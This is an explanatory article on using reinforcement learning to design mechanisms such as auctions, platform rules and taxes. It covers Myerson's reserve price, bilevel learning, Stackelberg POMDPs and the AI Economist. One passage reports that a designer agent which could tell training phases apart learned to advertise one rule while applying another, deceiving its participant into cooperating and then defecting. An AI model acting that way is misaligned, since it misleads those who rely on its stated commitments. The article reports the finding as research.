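# Using learning agents to design rules that govern other learning agents

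## What is a mechanism, and what does it mean to learn one?

Mechanism design is the branch of economics and game theory that studies how to write rules for people who will respond to them in their own interest. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns what participants do or report into outcomes and payments. Examples include auctions, tax schedules, voting systems and the procedure that matches donated kidneys to patients. Economists have mostly derived such rules by hand. Since the early 2000s computer scientists have also used algorithms to search for them, and in much recent work both the designer and the participants are learning systems. The designer tries out rules, the participants learn how to do well under each one, and the designer adjusts the rule in response to what they did.

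Designing a mechanism is difficult because a good outcome usually depends on private information, which is information that only the participants know, such as how much a buyer would pay or how much a worker could earn. Participants will disclose it only as far as it suits them.

### Two bidders and one painting

Suppose a seller has one painting, which is worth 10 to Anna and 6 to Ben. The seller doesn't know either value. Anna and Ben each submit one sealed bid, and the higher bid wins.

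If the winner pays her own bid, Anna gains nothing by bidding 10, because she would pay exactly what the painting is worth to her. She does best by bidding slightly more than Ben, but she cannot see his bid and has to guess. If she guesses too low, the painting goes to Ben, who values it less.

In a second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961, the winner pays the loser's bid instead. If Anna bids her true value of 10, she pays Ben's bid of 6 and gains 4. Bidding 7 or 50 would give her the same result, because her bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays. If she bid 5, she would lose a painting she could have bought at a profit. Ben could win only by bidding above 10, and he would then pay 10 for something worth 6 to him. Neither bidder can gain by misreporting their value. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of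 the field, uses a similar pair of buyers and adds a rule that gives both a reason to exaggerate rather than underbid: the highest bidder gets the item at a price fixed in advance.

A *best response is* the behaviour that serves a participant best, given the rules and what the others do. In a *Nash equilibrium*, each participant plays a best response to the others. When values are private, the usual version is *Bayes-Nash equilibrium*, which requires only that each participant does best on average over the values the others might have. A mechanism is *incentive compatible* if no participant gains by misreporting, and *strategy-proof* if this holds whatever the others report, as it does in the second-price auction. It is *individually rational* if no participant does worse by taking part than by staying away.

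Designers can usually consider only mechanisms that reward honesty without missing better results from rules that people game. The reason is the *revelation principle*, which *Complexity of Mechanism Design* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) explains by imagining an interface layer between the participants and the original rule. Participants tell the layer their true preferences, and the layer plays the original game for them, submitting the same lies they would have told. Take a pay-your-bid auction in which two bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, each bids half her value. A layer that asks for values and submits half of each produces the same winner and the same payment, and bidders now do best by reporting their true values.

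The principle works only if the layer knows how people would have played and it is practical to ask them for their preferences. Phelps, McBurney and Parsons point out in *Evolutionary Mechanism Design* that a stock exchange can rarely ask every trader for a valuation before each trade. Exchanges therefore match offers as they arrive, which is faster but gives up incentive compatibility.

The designer commits to a rule before the participants respond, so this is a *Stackelberg game*, where a leader moves first and followers react. Let θ be the rule, b(θ) the participants' behaviour under it, and W the designer's objective, such as revenue or a *social welfare function* that adds up participants' outcomes. The designer chooses θ to maximise W(θ, b(θ)). Because θ also changes behaviour, a rule that would do well against current behaviour may do badly once participants adjust to it.

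### Finding a reserve price by trial

Reinforcement learning improves behaviour through trial and error. The learner has a *policy*, often a neural network, which maps what it observes to an action. After acting, it receives a number called the *reward*. The policy has adjustable numbers called parameters, and the *gradient* lists how quickly average reward would change as each parameter increased. The training program estimates the gradient from experience and changes every parameter slightly in the direction that should raise average reward. For a participant, the action might be a bid and the reward its own profit. For the designer, the action is a rule and the reward is W. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), the best response of game theory and the basic improvement step of reinforcement learning are the same operation, which is why learning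 agents can replace the ideal responders of economic theory.

Choosing a reserve price for an auction is a small example of searching for a rule. Two bidders have independent values, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The seller runs a second-price auction with a reserve price r, in which bids below r do not count and the winner pays the higher of r and the other bid. For any fixed r, honest bidding is still a best response, so the designer can treat bids as values.

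- With probability r² both values are below r, and revenue is 0.
- With probability 2r(1 − r) exactly one value is above r, and revenue is r.
- With probability (1 − r)² both are above r, and revenue is the lower of the two, on average r + (1 − r)/3.

Weighting each revenue by its probability gives the expected revenue, R(r) = 1/3 + r² − (4/3)r³. It is 1/3 with no reserve and 5/12, or about 0.417, at r = 0.5. The slope, 2r(1 − 2r), is positive between 0 and 0.5 and negative above 0.5, so expected revenue is highest at r = 0.5.

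A learner can improve the reserve without the formula by simulating many pairs of bidders, comparing revenue at slightly higher and slightly lower reserves, and moving in the better direction. Starting from 0.2, with steps half the size of the slope, an exact gradient would take the reserve to 0.32, 0.44, 0.49 and then almost exactly 0.5. Slopes estimated from samples are noisier. Average revenue over 10,000 simulated auctions is typically off by about 0.003, so the learner can distinguish a reserve of 0.4 (revenue 0.408) from 0.5, but not 0.45 (0.414) from 0.5 with any confidence. The slope is also exactly zero at r = 0, so a learner that started there might never leave. A reserve of 0.5 also has a drawback that the reward does not measure, since the painting stays unsold a quarter of the time although both bidders want it.

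Roger Myerson had proved in 1981 that 0.5 is the right reserve price for this example. His method replaces each bidder's value v with a *virtual value*, v − (1 − F(v))/f(v), where F(v) is the probability that a bidder's value is below v and f is its density. The subtracted term reflects what the seller must leave to bidders so that they have no reason to understate their values. Myerson showed that the expected revenue of an incentive-compatible auction equals the expected virtual value of the winner, as long as a bidder with the lowest possible value gains nothing. The seller should therefore sell to the bidder with the highest virtual value, and keep the item if every virtual value is negative. (Some distributions need an extra smoothing step.) In the example the virtual value is 2v − 1, which reaches zero at v = 0.5. Myerson's proof shows that no auction of any form can earn more in this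 setting, whereas the learner only compared reserve prices.

### Where theory runs out

Myerson's solution covers one item, and the problem is already mostly unsolved for two items and two bidders. Suppose all four values are uniform between 0 and 1, and each bidder values the pair at the sum of the two items' values. Selling the items separately with Myerson's auction then earns 2 × 5/12, or about 0.833. The best learned auction, from the neural-network method GemNet, earns about 0.876. Nobody knows the optimum, but *Revenue-optimal auctions for two additive bidders with two uniformly valued items* (Okada and Mikami, 2026) cites a computed upper bound of 0.892.

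Okada and Mikami solved a neighbouring case, in which values lie between c and c + 1 and c is at least 91/15 (about 6.07). The optimal auction splits the items only if each bidder values a different item more than her rival does by over 1/3. Otherwise the bidder with the higher total value gets both, subject to a reserve price on the pair. This is the first exact formula for several such bidders and items with independent, identically distributed continuous values. The review *Differentiable Economics* had reported that no closed-form solution existed for selling two items to two bidders, which is now only partly true.

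Computing an optimal auction instead of deriving it is also difficult. With ten possible values for each of five items, a buyer can have 100,000 different sets of preferences, and two buyers can submit ten billion combinations of reports, each of which needs an outcome and payments. Liu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Item Auctions with I.I.D. Values*, found an explicit strategy-proof optimum when every value is one of two numbers. They also proved that when the number of possible values can grow, finding the optimum is #P-hard, even with a single buyer or with only two items. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to difficult combinatorial puzzles.

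The tax problem is harder to formulate. People respond to a tax by changing how much they work and when they report income. Their choices affect prices and other people's wages, which changes the problem the following year. Tacchetti and colleagues note that closed-form theories of taxation cover only one or two rounds of earning and rely on strong assumptions about how much income responds to tax. The AI Economist, a system in which a learning designer sets taxes for learning workers, was an attempt to overcome these limits.

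Theory sometimes proves that a designer's goals cannot all be met. Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, in general, no market with private values on both sides can be efficient, balance its budget and leave every trader willing to take part. A market designer then has to decide how much of each property to give up. Phelps and colleagues complain that classical auction theory shows only whether each goal is attainable, which is little help in comparing compromises. A search that scores every candidate rule is better suited to comparing them, although somebody still has to choose how much weight each property gets.

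### From automated design to deep learning

Conitzer and Sandholm proposed in 2002 that a computer should design a new mechanism for each situation. Given the participants, their possible preferences, the probabilities of those preferences and an objective, the computer finds the best non-manipulable rule for that case. The rule does not have to work for preferences that cannot occur, so a suitable one can sometimes exist even when theorems show that no rule works for all preferences. They showed that if the rule must pick one definite outcome for each set of reports, the problem is NP-complete even with two participants, which in practice means that no known method solves large cases efficiently. The problem is much easier if the rule can use lotteries, because the unknowns are then probabilities and the objective and honesty constraints are linear in them, so linear programming can find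 the answer. The number of unknowns still grows exponentially with the number of participants.

At about the same time, Dave Cliff used a genetic algorithm, which breeds and mutates candidate solutions, to tune a single number controlling whether buyers or sellers make the offers. According to *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009), one end of the number's range resembles an English auction and the other a Dutch auction, and the search settled on a value that matches no familiar auction type.

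In *Co-evolutionary auction mechanism design*, Phelps, McBurney and colleagues evolved the pricing rule together with the traders. Their simulated electricity market had three buyers, three sellers and an auctioneer, each represented by a population of 100 small programs. Selection favoured traders that increased their own profit and auctioneers that increased total profit. Over 10,000 generations, the market captured on average 94.5% of the available gains from trade once it had stabilised, compared with 74.3% when the pricing rule was fixed and only the traders evolved. However, the traders' private values never changed during these runs, and Phelps and colleagues concluded that this probably explained the high score. If a buyer's value is always 20 and a seller's is always 10, an auctioneer can do well by ignoring the bids and always setting the price at 15, but that rule stops working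 when the values change. With random values and a narrower choice of rules, the market captured around 86% of the available gains.

Pardoe, Stone and colleagues (2006), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, dropped the assumption of fully rational bidders and studied auctions that adapt to bidders' actual behaviour. Deep learning then greatly enlarged the range of rules that could be searched, because a neural network can represent an allocation and payment rule with thousands of adjustable parameters. Brero, Eden and colleagues (2020) applied reinforcement learning to sales in which the designer approaches buyers one at a time and quotes prices. The learned policy sets who is approached next and at what price, based on who has bought so far. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the benefit is largest when buyers' values are correlated, since early purchases then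 give information about later buyers.

Proofs have mostly not kept up with this growth in scale. Some network designs guarantee honest bidding by construction, but *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a history of the field, classifies automated design as a way of finding numerical solutions without guaranteeing that they are optimal.

### Truthful, learning and imitated participants

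Each of these searches needs a stand-in for the people who will live under the rule. There are three main options, and the choice among them can change which rule the search selects.

The simplest approach is to assume *truthful participants*. Researchers confine the search to rules that make honesty a best response, at least approximately, and simulated participants report their values. The reserve-price example worked this way. This approach needs only a sample of values and no model of behaviour, but it fails badly if the search includes rules outside that class. Suppose the designer could also choose a pay-your-bid auction while its simulated bidders went on bidding honestly. Revenue would appear to be 2/3, the average of the higher of two values, and the designer would pick that rule. In equilibrium, however, bidders would bid half their values and revenue would be 1/3, less than the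 5/12 the seller would have earned from the second-price auction with its reserve.

*Participants who learn* could discover that bidding less raises their payoff, so the designer would see a figure much closer to 1/3. Training a designer against such participants is two-level learning, and it is unstable. Garrido-Merchán notes that a learner can treat the others as part of a fixed environment only while their behaviour stays the same, and here everyone is changing at once. Agents trained to maximise a payoff also may not behave like people, who dislike losses more than they like equal gains and often rely on rules of thumb.

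The third option is to use *participants imitated from human data*. Researchers record people playing under some existing rules and train neural networks, called behavioural clones, to reproduce their choices, including ones that no payoff-maximiser would make. But a clone is trained only on behaviour under those rules. Clones of people who bid honestly in second-price auctions might well keep bidding honestly after a switch to pay-your-bid, and the designer would again expect 2/3. Tacchetti and colleagues regard this as a general paradox of designing for people, because finding a good mechanism takes a good model of human behaviour, and training that model takes data from people already living under the mechanism.

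## How can a designer learn while the participants are learning too?

When participants learn, the designer's problem of maximising W(θ, b(θ)) contains theirs, because the behaviour b(θ) is made up of best responses. Each participant i chooses b_i to maximise its own payoff u_i. Mathematicians call this kind of problem *bilevel optimisation*.

The designer can solve the problem directly by fixing a rule, training the participants until none of them can improve, recording W, and repeating with another rule. This usually takes too much computation, because each rule requires a complete training run. Practical methods stop the participants' training early, train both sides at once, or replace the participants with something faster. Any of these shortcuts can change which rule the designer chooses.

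### Taxing one worker

Suppose a worker earns a wage w = 10 per unit of labour and pays a share t of her income in tax. She chooses labour l to maximise (1 − t)wl − l²/2, her after-tax income minus a penalty for effort. Setting the derivative with respect to l to zero gives her best response, l = 10(1 − t). The designer wants to maximise tax revenue, twl. Substituting her best response gives revenue of 100t(1 − t), which peaks at t = 0.5, where she supplies 5 units of labour and pays 25 in tax.

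Suppose the designer learns by following the slope of revenue, treating the worker's labour as fixed. It starts at t = 0.2, where the worker works 8 units and pays 16. With labour held at 8, the slope is wl = 80, so the designer raises the tax. At t = 0.5, her labour has fallen to 5 and revenue has risen to 25, but the designer's slope is still 50. At t = 0.9, revenue is down to 9 and the slope is 10. The slope stays positive as long as she works at all, so the designer raises the tax to 1, she stops working, and revenue falls to 0. A worker who learned faster would not prevent this, because the designer's slope ignores how her labour responds to the tax.

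The worker's problem shifts too, so this example shows the instability of two-level learning in its simplest form. Labour of 8 was her best choice at a tax of 0.2, but at 0.5 it gives her a payoff of 8, while labour of 5 would give her 12.5.

### Looking one learning step ahead

The correct slope of revenue has two terms:

dR/dt = wl + tw · (dl/dt)

The first term is the gain from taxing existing income more heavily, and the second is the loss from reduced work. At her best response dl/dt = −10, so the slope is 100(1 − t) − 100t, which is zero at t = 0.5. In Garrido-Merchán's general version, the response term comes from the second derivatives of the participant's payoff. This worker's payoff curves downwards in labour at a rate of 1, and each unit of tax lowers the payoff's slope in labour by 10, so labour falls by 10/1 = 10 per unit of tax.

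If the participant is a neural network, this calculation involves inverting a matrix with one row for every parameter. A cheaper approach is to look ahead by a single learning step. Suppose the worker learns by gradient ascent with step size α. The slope of her payoff is 10(1 − t) − l, so one step takes her to

l′ = l + α(10(1 − t) − l).

Revenue after the step is 10t · l′. Since l′ falls by 10α for each unit of tax, the designer's slope is

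dR/dt = 10l′ − 100αt.

Training reaches a fixed point when the worker has no reason to change l, so that l′ = l = 10(1 − t), and the designer's slope is also zero. These conditions require 100(1 − t) = 100αt, or t = 1/(1 + α).

With α = 1, the worker reaches her best response in one step, and the tax settles at the correct 0.5. With α = 0.1, the designer counts only a tenth of the eventual fall in labour, so the tax settles near 0.91 and revenue is about 8.3, a third of the maximum. This error would not be visible in the training curves, because both gradients are zero and both sides have stopped changing.

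Looking further ahead mostly fixes this. With ten steps of size 0.1, the tax settles at 0.61 and revenue at 23.9; with twenty steps, they settle at 0.53 and 24.9. Looking further ahead takes more time and memory, because the program has to store each learning step to differentiate through it. One-step lookahead is still common, and is the basis of LOLA, a method for influencing how an opponent learns, and LIO, in which agents learn to pay each other rewards.

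### Training both sides at once

In simultaneous training, the designer sets a rule at regular intervals, and the participants act many times under each rule. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then updates both sides from what each has experienced, without an inner training run for the participants.

Participants must be able to observe the rule for a designer to avoid the problem the tax designer had above. A worker whose network takes the tax rate as an input learns a response to each rate, such as 8 units at a tax of 0.2 and 5 units at 0.5, instead of a single number. A designer that tries both rates then collects 16 and 25, amounts that already reflect her response to each rate.

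She can only have learned such a schedule if she has practised under many rates. In these systems, the participants therefore train under random rules first, and the designer starts learning once they respond sensibly. The AI Economist does this. It also phases in labour costs and taxes, and rewards its planner for keeping the rates varied. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes another simulated economy, which Curry and colleagues built in 2022, with 100 worker-consumers, 10 firms and a government. Its learners found only trivial behaviour without a curriculum that introduced consumers, firms and government in stages.

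Staging does not remove the underlying problem. As the designer narrows its choice of rules, participants get less practice with the rest, and their responses to those rules can become outdated. Gerstgrasser and Parkes (2022) note in *Oracles & Followers* that the AI Economist is not guaranteed to reach a Stackelberg solution, because its workers do not train to convergence under each tax policy. Simultaneous training can also require a lot of compute. The survey puts the AI Economist's main runs at several thousand GPU-hours.

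Large populations require even more computation if every participant has to model every other. Mi and colleagues (2025) instead have each participant respond to the overall distribution of behaviour, an approach called a *mean field*, so computation grows in proportion to the number of participants rather than its square. Their method alternates between training the participants to a near-best response with the designer fixed and training the designer with the participants fixed. It has run with 1,000 participants.

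### Fresh participants for every rule

Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *The Good Shepherd*, keep the two loops nested. For each version of the rule, their program

- draws new participants with random parameters,
- lets them take a fixed number of learning steps while the rule stays the same,
- adds up the designer's reward over those steps, and
- only then updates the designer.

No participant ever faces a moving rule from the designer, and none carries over habits from an earlier one.

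If the simulator is differentiable and the designer has access to the participants' internals, the designer can differentiate the total reward through every learning step. Otherwise, it uses an evolutionary method. It makes many copies of the rule with small random changes, tests each copy on its own group of learners, and moves the rule towards the changes that earned more reward. This method needs only the rewards, but it is slow. On a set of twelve repeated two-player games, training took 10,000 designer updates, each with 256 copies and 50 learning steps, which Gerstgrasser and Parkes put at 1.28 billion steps of play. In eleven of the games, the trained agents did as well against learning opponents as the best of the standard strategies, such as tit-for-tat, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma they did much better.

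Their second test is closer to an economic mechanism. Four players with unequal endowments each decide what share to put into a common pool, the pool grows by 60%, and the designer decides how to divide it. Equal division gives players an incentive to contribute nothing and still collect part of what the others put in. Among simulated learners, the learned rule produced higher total welfare than equal division, random division, or division in proportion to either the amount each player contributed or the share of their endowment they contributed.

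Balaguer and colleagues then tested the rules on people, in 236 groups of four who played for real money. Each group played a ten-round game under equal division, then ten-round games under two other mechanisms. The learned rule again outperformed the others. However, the researchers excluded 39% of all responses from the analysis because these were random contributions that the program had substituted for people who dropped out. The people who stayed had still been reacting to those random contributions, and they may have differed from those who left. The result is encouraging evidence that the rule transfers to people, but it is weaker than the number of groups suggests.

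This designer's reward includes the period when participants are still learning, which favours rules that do well before anyone has adjusted. In the tax example, suppose new workers start with 5 units of labour on average and learn with step size 0.1. A tax of 0.97 raises the most total revenue over their first ten steps, but it would bring in only 3.2 once they had adapted. Over fifty steps the best tax is 0.56, much closer to the best long-run tax.

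*Stackelberg POMDP* (Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2022) measured this effect in a small coordination game with two stable outcomes, worth 2 and 1 to the designer. When the designer was scored only after the participant had finished learning, all 25 runs reached the better outcome. When rewards earned during learning also counted, five of the 25 did. The paper accepts that counting those rewards is legitimate if the designer cares about the learning period, as it might when the participants are people, who have to live through the adjustment.

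### Participants who read the rule

Retraining participants for every rule is wasteful if the rules resemble one another. Gerstgrasser and Parkes instead train one participant to respond to a whole family of rules. It first plays against randomly chosen rules, with a description of the current rule in its input. For the tax, that description would be the number t. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, it is the designer's move in a few situations, such as at the start of the game and after the other player defects. The researchers then freeze the participant and train the designer, querying it about the same situations at the start of every episode. On the twelve games used by Balaguer and colleagues, this method matched the earlier results in about 50,000 steps, including the participant's training.

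The speed depends on whether a short description captures what matters about the rule and whether the participant uses that description. A participant can fail to use it. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues later applied the method to two players of the video game *Space Invaders* who could trade ammunition, a seller with a standard network did not reliably vary its prices with the buyer's announced limit, so the team had to build a special component. Once the method worked, the average price was 0.66 when the seller committed to a policy first and 0.24 when the buyer did. They have so far used the method with only one participant at a time, and extending it to several who also respond to each other is an open problem.

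Gerstgrasser and Parkes proved that reinforcement learning can fail to find the best rule when the questions are left out and the participant responds perfectly from the first move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a designer can sustain cooperation by threatening to retaliate. If the participant anticipates this and always cooperates, the designer never has to retaliate, so its training data contain nothing about what the threat achieves. The algorithm may then unlearn the threat.

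The Stackelberg POMDP avoids this by including the participants' learning in the designer's experience. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the learner sees only part of the situation.) Every episode has two phases. In the response phase, participants learn by repeatedly querying the rule, and the designer receives no reward. In the reward phase, they play the game with their behaviour fixed, and the designer receives its reward. Training credits that reward to the designer's actions in both phases.

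A toy game from the same work shows why both matter. The designer plays 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. A participant watches this play and copies it. The designer then plays again, receiving 2 if the participant copied a 1, and losing 1 if its own second play is a 1. Its average payoff is 2p − p = p, so it should always play 1. An algorithm that credits only the second play counts the loss from playing 1 but not the gain from being copied, so it lowers p. This is the same error as treating the worker's labour as fixed. After 1,000 updates, p was 0.99 when the algorithm credited both plays and 0.01 when it credited only the second.

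The designer must also follow the same rule in both phases. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues let the designer see which phase it was in, it learned to advertise one rule and apply another. Its answers led the participant to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and it then defected in the game that counted. It scored 0 per round this way, compared with −0.8 for an honest designer.

Their most realistic experiment is about an online platform where two sellers set prices with Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that can arrive at collusive prices without being told to collude. The platform decides which sellers to display and aims to maximise consumer surplus, roughly the value buyers get beyond what they pay. It does not know the sellers' costs. To evaluate a display rule, the program trained both sellers from scratch until neither had changed its policy for 100,000 rounds. Each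 training run of the designer needed 20,000 such evaluations.

On average, the learned rules gave 8.4% more consumer surplus than the best fixed price cap. Results varied a lot, with 20 of the 25 runs beating the cap and five falling well short of it. A simple rule that mostly displays the cheaper seller, within an upper and a lower limit, scored 0.736, compared with the learned rules' average of 0.697. The researchers tuned those two limits by checking all 120 combinations, which is practical only when someone has already thought of the right kind of rule.

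### Learning a model of the society

All of these methods need a simulator that can run millions of trials. In *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) try to reduce the number of real interactions by learning a model of the participants. The model predicts what will happen next from the current state and rule, and an estimate of each participant's hidden traits, such as skill or preferences.

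Training repeats a cycle that starts with the designer acting in the real environment and recording the results. One network then reads each complete record and assigns traits to the participants, choosing the traits that make the model's predictions most accurate, so nobody has to label them. A second network learns to guess the same traits from the early part of a record, because in use the designer cannot wait for the complete record. Finally, the designer trains on both the real records and ones that the model generates.

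In the tax example, the hidden trait might be how much the worker dislikes effort. If supplying l units of labour reduces her payoff by cl²/2, her best choice at a tax of t is to supply 10(1 − t)/c units. A worker who supplies 8 units at a tax of 0.2 must have c = 1, so the designer can predict that she would supply 5 units at a tax of 0.5 without trying that tax.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on choosing sites for facilities, assigning agents to teams, and setting taxes for four workers in the AI Economist's simulated world. In the first two tasks, it earned more reward with fewer real interactions than both a standard algorithm without a model and models that do not infer traits. In the tax task, it produced about as much output as the standard algorithm, and incomes were more equal.

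Their mathematical justification assumes that a participant with given traits always responds to a rule in the same way. That is true of the rule-following agents in the siting task, but the workers in the tax task were still learning. Suppose the tax has just risen to 0.5 and a worker still supplies 8 units out of habit. The model would infer c = 0.625, which understates how much she minds effort. It would then predict that she supplies 12.8 units at a tax of 0.2, when she would actually supply 8. New records correct such errors only after the designer has acted on the wrong predictions.

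### What the convergence proofs cover

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that the best policy in their two-phase problem is also the best rule for the designer to commit to, given how the participants respond. The theorem does not show that training will find that policy, and the five poor runs on the platform suggest that it may not.

Proofs about training itself need stronger assumptions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues review several, including one by Frankel and colleagues (2025) for participants who keep learning while the rule changes. It assumes that the participants have a single equilibrium under each rule, that this equilibrium shifts smoothly as the rule changes, and that each round of learning brings them closer to it. Reaching the best rule overall also requires the designer's objective to have a single peak once it accounts for the participants' response. The tax example has these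 properties, but there is generally no assurance that large simulated economies of neural networks do. Other proofs show only that training reaches a stationary point, where the slope of the designer's objective is zero. That point can be a poor rule, like the reserve price of zero in the earlier auction example.

*Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) studies a designer that can pay a participant for taking particular actions, when neither side knows the environment in advance. The designer first estimates which payments are large enough to change the participant's behaviour, then uses them to steer it. Provided the participant explores enough and is close to a no-regret learner, the average welfare loss per episode shrinks towards zero as the number of episodes grows. Losses during the estimation phase can still be substantial, which matters if the participants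 are people.

### When participants could settle in more than one way

With several participants, the behaviour b(θ) that follows from a rule may not be unique. Suppose two workers each earn a wage of 10 only if the other is working too. At any tax rate t below 1, both supplying 10(1 − t) units of labour is an equilibrium, and so is neither working. A tax of 0.5 therefore raises either 50 or nothing. Simulated workers who start with random positive amounts of labour will always reach the productive equilibrium, so the designer will never see the other one, even though real workers who started out idle would stay idle under the same tax.

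Theorists usually assume that participants will choose either the equilibrium the designer likes best (the optimistic convention) or the one the designer likes least (the pessimistic convention). The pessimistic convention is safer but difficult to compute. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cite a proof that it is NP-hard even with only two participants in a one-shot game with known payoffs. Gerstgrasser and Parkes instead define the participants' response as whatever a specified procedure returns, which may be a random choice among equilibria. This makes the designer's problem well defined, but the solution then depends on the procedure.

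The choice of convention can matter even with one participant. In a two-action game that Garrido-Merchán works through, the designer commits to playing its first action with probability p. Below p = 0.5, the participant gives the response the designer wants, and the designer earns 3 + p. Above 0.5, the participant switches and the designer earns 1 + p. The optimum is exactly at 0.5, where the participant is indifferent and the designer earns either 3.5 or 1.5, depending on which response the participant chooses. As a learner raises p from below, its payoff climbs steadily until p reaches 0.5. In practice it is better to stop slightly short, at p = 0.49 for example, and accept 3.49.

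Designers can sometimes influence which equilibrium participants reach. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Brian Hu Zhang and others showing that a mediator who knows the players' payoffs can steer no-regret learners to a chosen equilibrium with payments that become negligible per round. The learned display rules had a similar effect without payments. One of the best differed from the hand-designed rule only for 70 combinations of unequal prices. These differences changed the profits sellers earned while exploring. When costs were low, all 25 simulated pairs of sellers settled on a price of about 1.31 under the learned rule. Under the hand-designed rule, 20 of 25 pairs did, and the other five settled on higher prices. Gerstgrasser and colleagues leave open whether the advantage would hold for sellers using a different learning algorithm.

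## What did two-level learning find when it set taxes?

The AI Economist, built by a team led from the software company Salesforce, is the best-known attempt to set economic policy by two-level learning. Its designer agent sets income tax rates for a small group of simulated workers, who learn what work to do, how much of it, and when. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) first reported that learned taxes improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16% compared with a leading formula from tax theory. The journal version (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) reports smaller gains and explains much more fully where they came from.

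### A small world of gatherers and builders

The main simulation, Gather-Trade-Build, takes place on a grid of 25 by 25 squares for four workers, or 40 by 40 for ten. Wood and stone appear at random on certain squares. A worker can move, collect them, offer to buy or sell one unit at a price of up to 10 coins, or use one unit of each to build a house. The builder earns 10 to 30 coins per house, depending on a building skill that never changes. Moving, gathering, trading and building all require labour. Each run lasts ten tax years of 100 steps.

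A worker with C coins who has done L units of labour in total has utility

u = (C^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − L,

where the positive number η sets how quickly extra coins lose their value. With η = 0.5, for example, 21 more coins add 2 to the utility of a worker who has 100 coins, but only about 1 to that of a worker who has 400. The researchers did not program any division of labour. Even so, workers with little building skill learned to gather materials and sell them, while the most skilled learned to buy materials and build.

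At the start of each tax year, the designer sets marginal rates for seven income brackets, with boundaries at 9, 39, 84, 160, 204 and 510 coins. Each rate applies only to the part of a worker's income inside that bracket. A rate can be any multiple of 5% from 0 to 100%, which allows about 1.8 billion schedules. At the end of the year, all the revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares. The designer sees market prices, each worker's possessions and last year's incomes, but not anyone's skill.

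Zheng and colleagues trained separate designers for two social welfare functions. One multiplies productivity, the total number of coins, by equality, which is 1 when everyone has the same amount and 0 when one worker has everything. (Equality is 1 − N/(N − 1) times the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, for N workers.) If four workers have 10, 10, 20 and 60 coins, productivity is 100 and equality is 0.47, so the score is 47. A tax that left them with 16, 16, 20 and 28 coins would score 67, even though productivity would fall by a fifth. The other function averages the workers' utilities, weighted by the inverse of their incomes, so a worker who earns 20 coins counts five times as much as one who earns 100.

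### Why the workers practised on random taxes

Training began with 50 million steps without taxes. The penalty for labour was small at first and gradually increased. Most actions require labour and few earn money, so an untrained agent that faced the full penalty immediately could learn to do nothing.

Training then continued for another billion steps with taxes in place. The researchers raised the highest permitted rate gradually, for the same reason. They also gave the designer an entropy bonus, a reward for choosing unpredictably, which kept its early rates close to random while the workers learned to respond. As the bonus shrank, the designer began to choose rates that raised its own objective. When the researchers reduced the bonus too quickly, the designer failed to improve, in part because it was evaluating taxes by the behaviour of workers who had not yet learned to respond sensibly.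 Even with the full training procedure, the designer's score swung widely before it settled.

All the workers use the same neural network and differ only in what they observe, such as their skill, position and possessions. This speeds up training, but *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that it also prevents any worker from learning something before its competitors do. The simulation therefore leaves out the period after a real tax reform when only a few people have found a way to pay less.

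### The Saez formula

The main alternative to the learned taxes was a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It depends on the *elasticity* of income, the percentage by which people's income rises when the share they keep after tax rises by 1%. The worker in the earlier example, who supplied 10(1 − t) units of labour at a wage of 10, had an elasticity of 1.

To see where the formula comes from, imagine raising the marginal rate slightly in a narrow band of incomes around z. Everyone who earns more than z pays a little more, but has no new reason to work less, because the rate on their next coin is the same as before. People inside the band do keep less of their next coin, so they earn less and the government loses revenue. At the best rate, the value of the extra revenue from those above the band exactly offsets the loss from those inside it. Solving for the rate gives

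τ(z) = (1 − G(z)) / (1 − G(z) + a(z)e(z)).

Here G(z) is the average weight that the objective puts on a coin held by someone who earns more than z, scaled so that the average over the whole population is 1. a(z) equals z·f(z)/(1 − F(z)), where f is the density of incomes and F(z) is the share of people who earn less than z. It is large when many people earn close to z and few earn more. e(z) is the elasticity. If G is 0.25, a is 2 and e is 0.5, the best marginal rate is 0.75/1.75, or about 43%.

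This derivation assumes that each person decides once how much to work and that nobody's choice affects anyone else's income. Zheng and colleagues first tested their method in an economy of 100 workers that meets both conditions. The learned tax rates closely matched the formula's, and the difference in welfare was not statistically significant. Welfare was substantially lower under a simplified version of the US federal income tax and under no tax. The designer had therefore found a known optimum without the formula, much as a learner can find Myerson's reserve price by trial and error.

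### What the designer gained in the larger simulation

No known formula gives the best tax in Gather-Trade-Build. With four workers, the learned taxes beat the Saez formula by more than 8% on weighted utility and more than 12% on equality times productivity. With ten workers on a similar map, the gains were 2% and 8.6%. The learned taxes also scored highest on four other maps, where water separated the ten workers into two groups. These differences were statistically significant with one exception. On a map where only two workers, both of middling skill, could reach the richer half, the learned tax did not significantly beat the US-style tax on equality times productivity.

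The US-style tax often did better than the Saez formula on equality times productivity, especially with ten workers. A gain of 8.6% over Saez may therefore overstate the advantage over the best simple alternative.

For four workers, the designer learned to set the highest marginal rates, on average, on incomes between 39 and 160 coins, and the lowest on the brackets on either side, from 9 to 39 and from 160 to 510. Under this schedule the least skilled workers earned 9% more from trading, and the most skilled worker transferred 46% more to the others. Far fewer incomes reached the top bracket than under the other taxes, and many more fell just below it.

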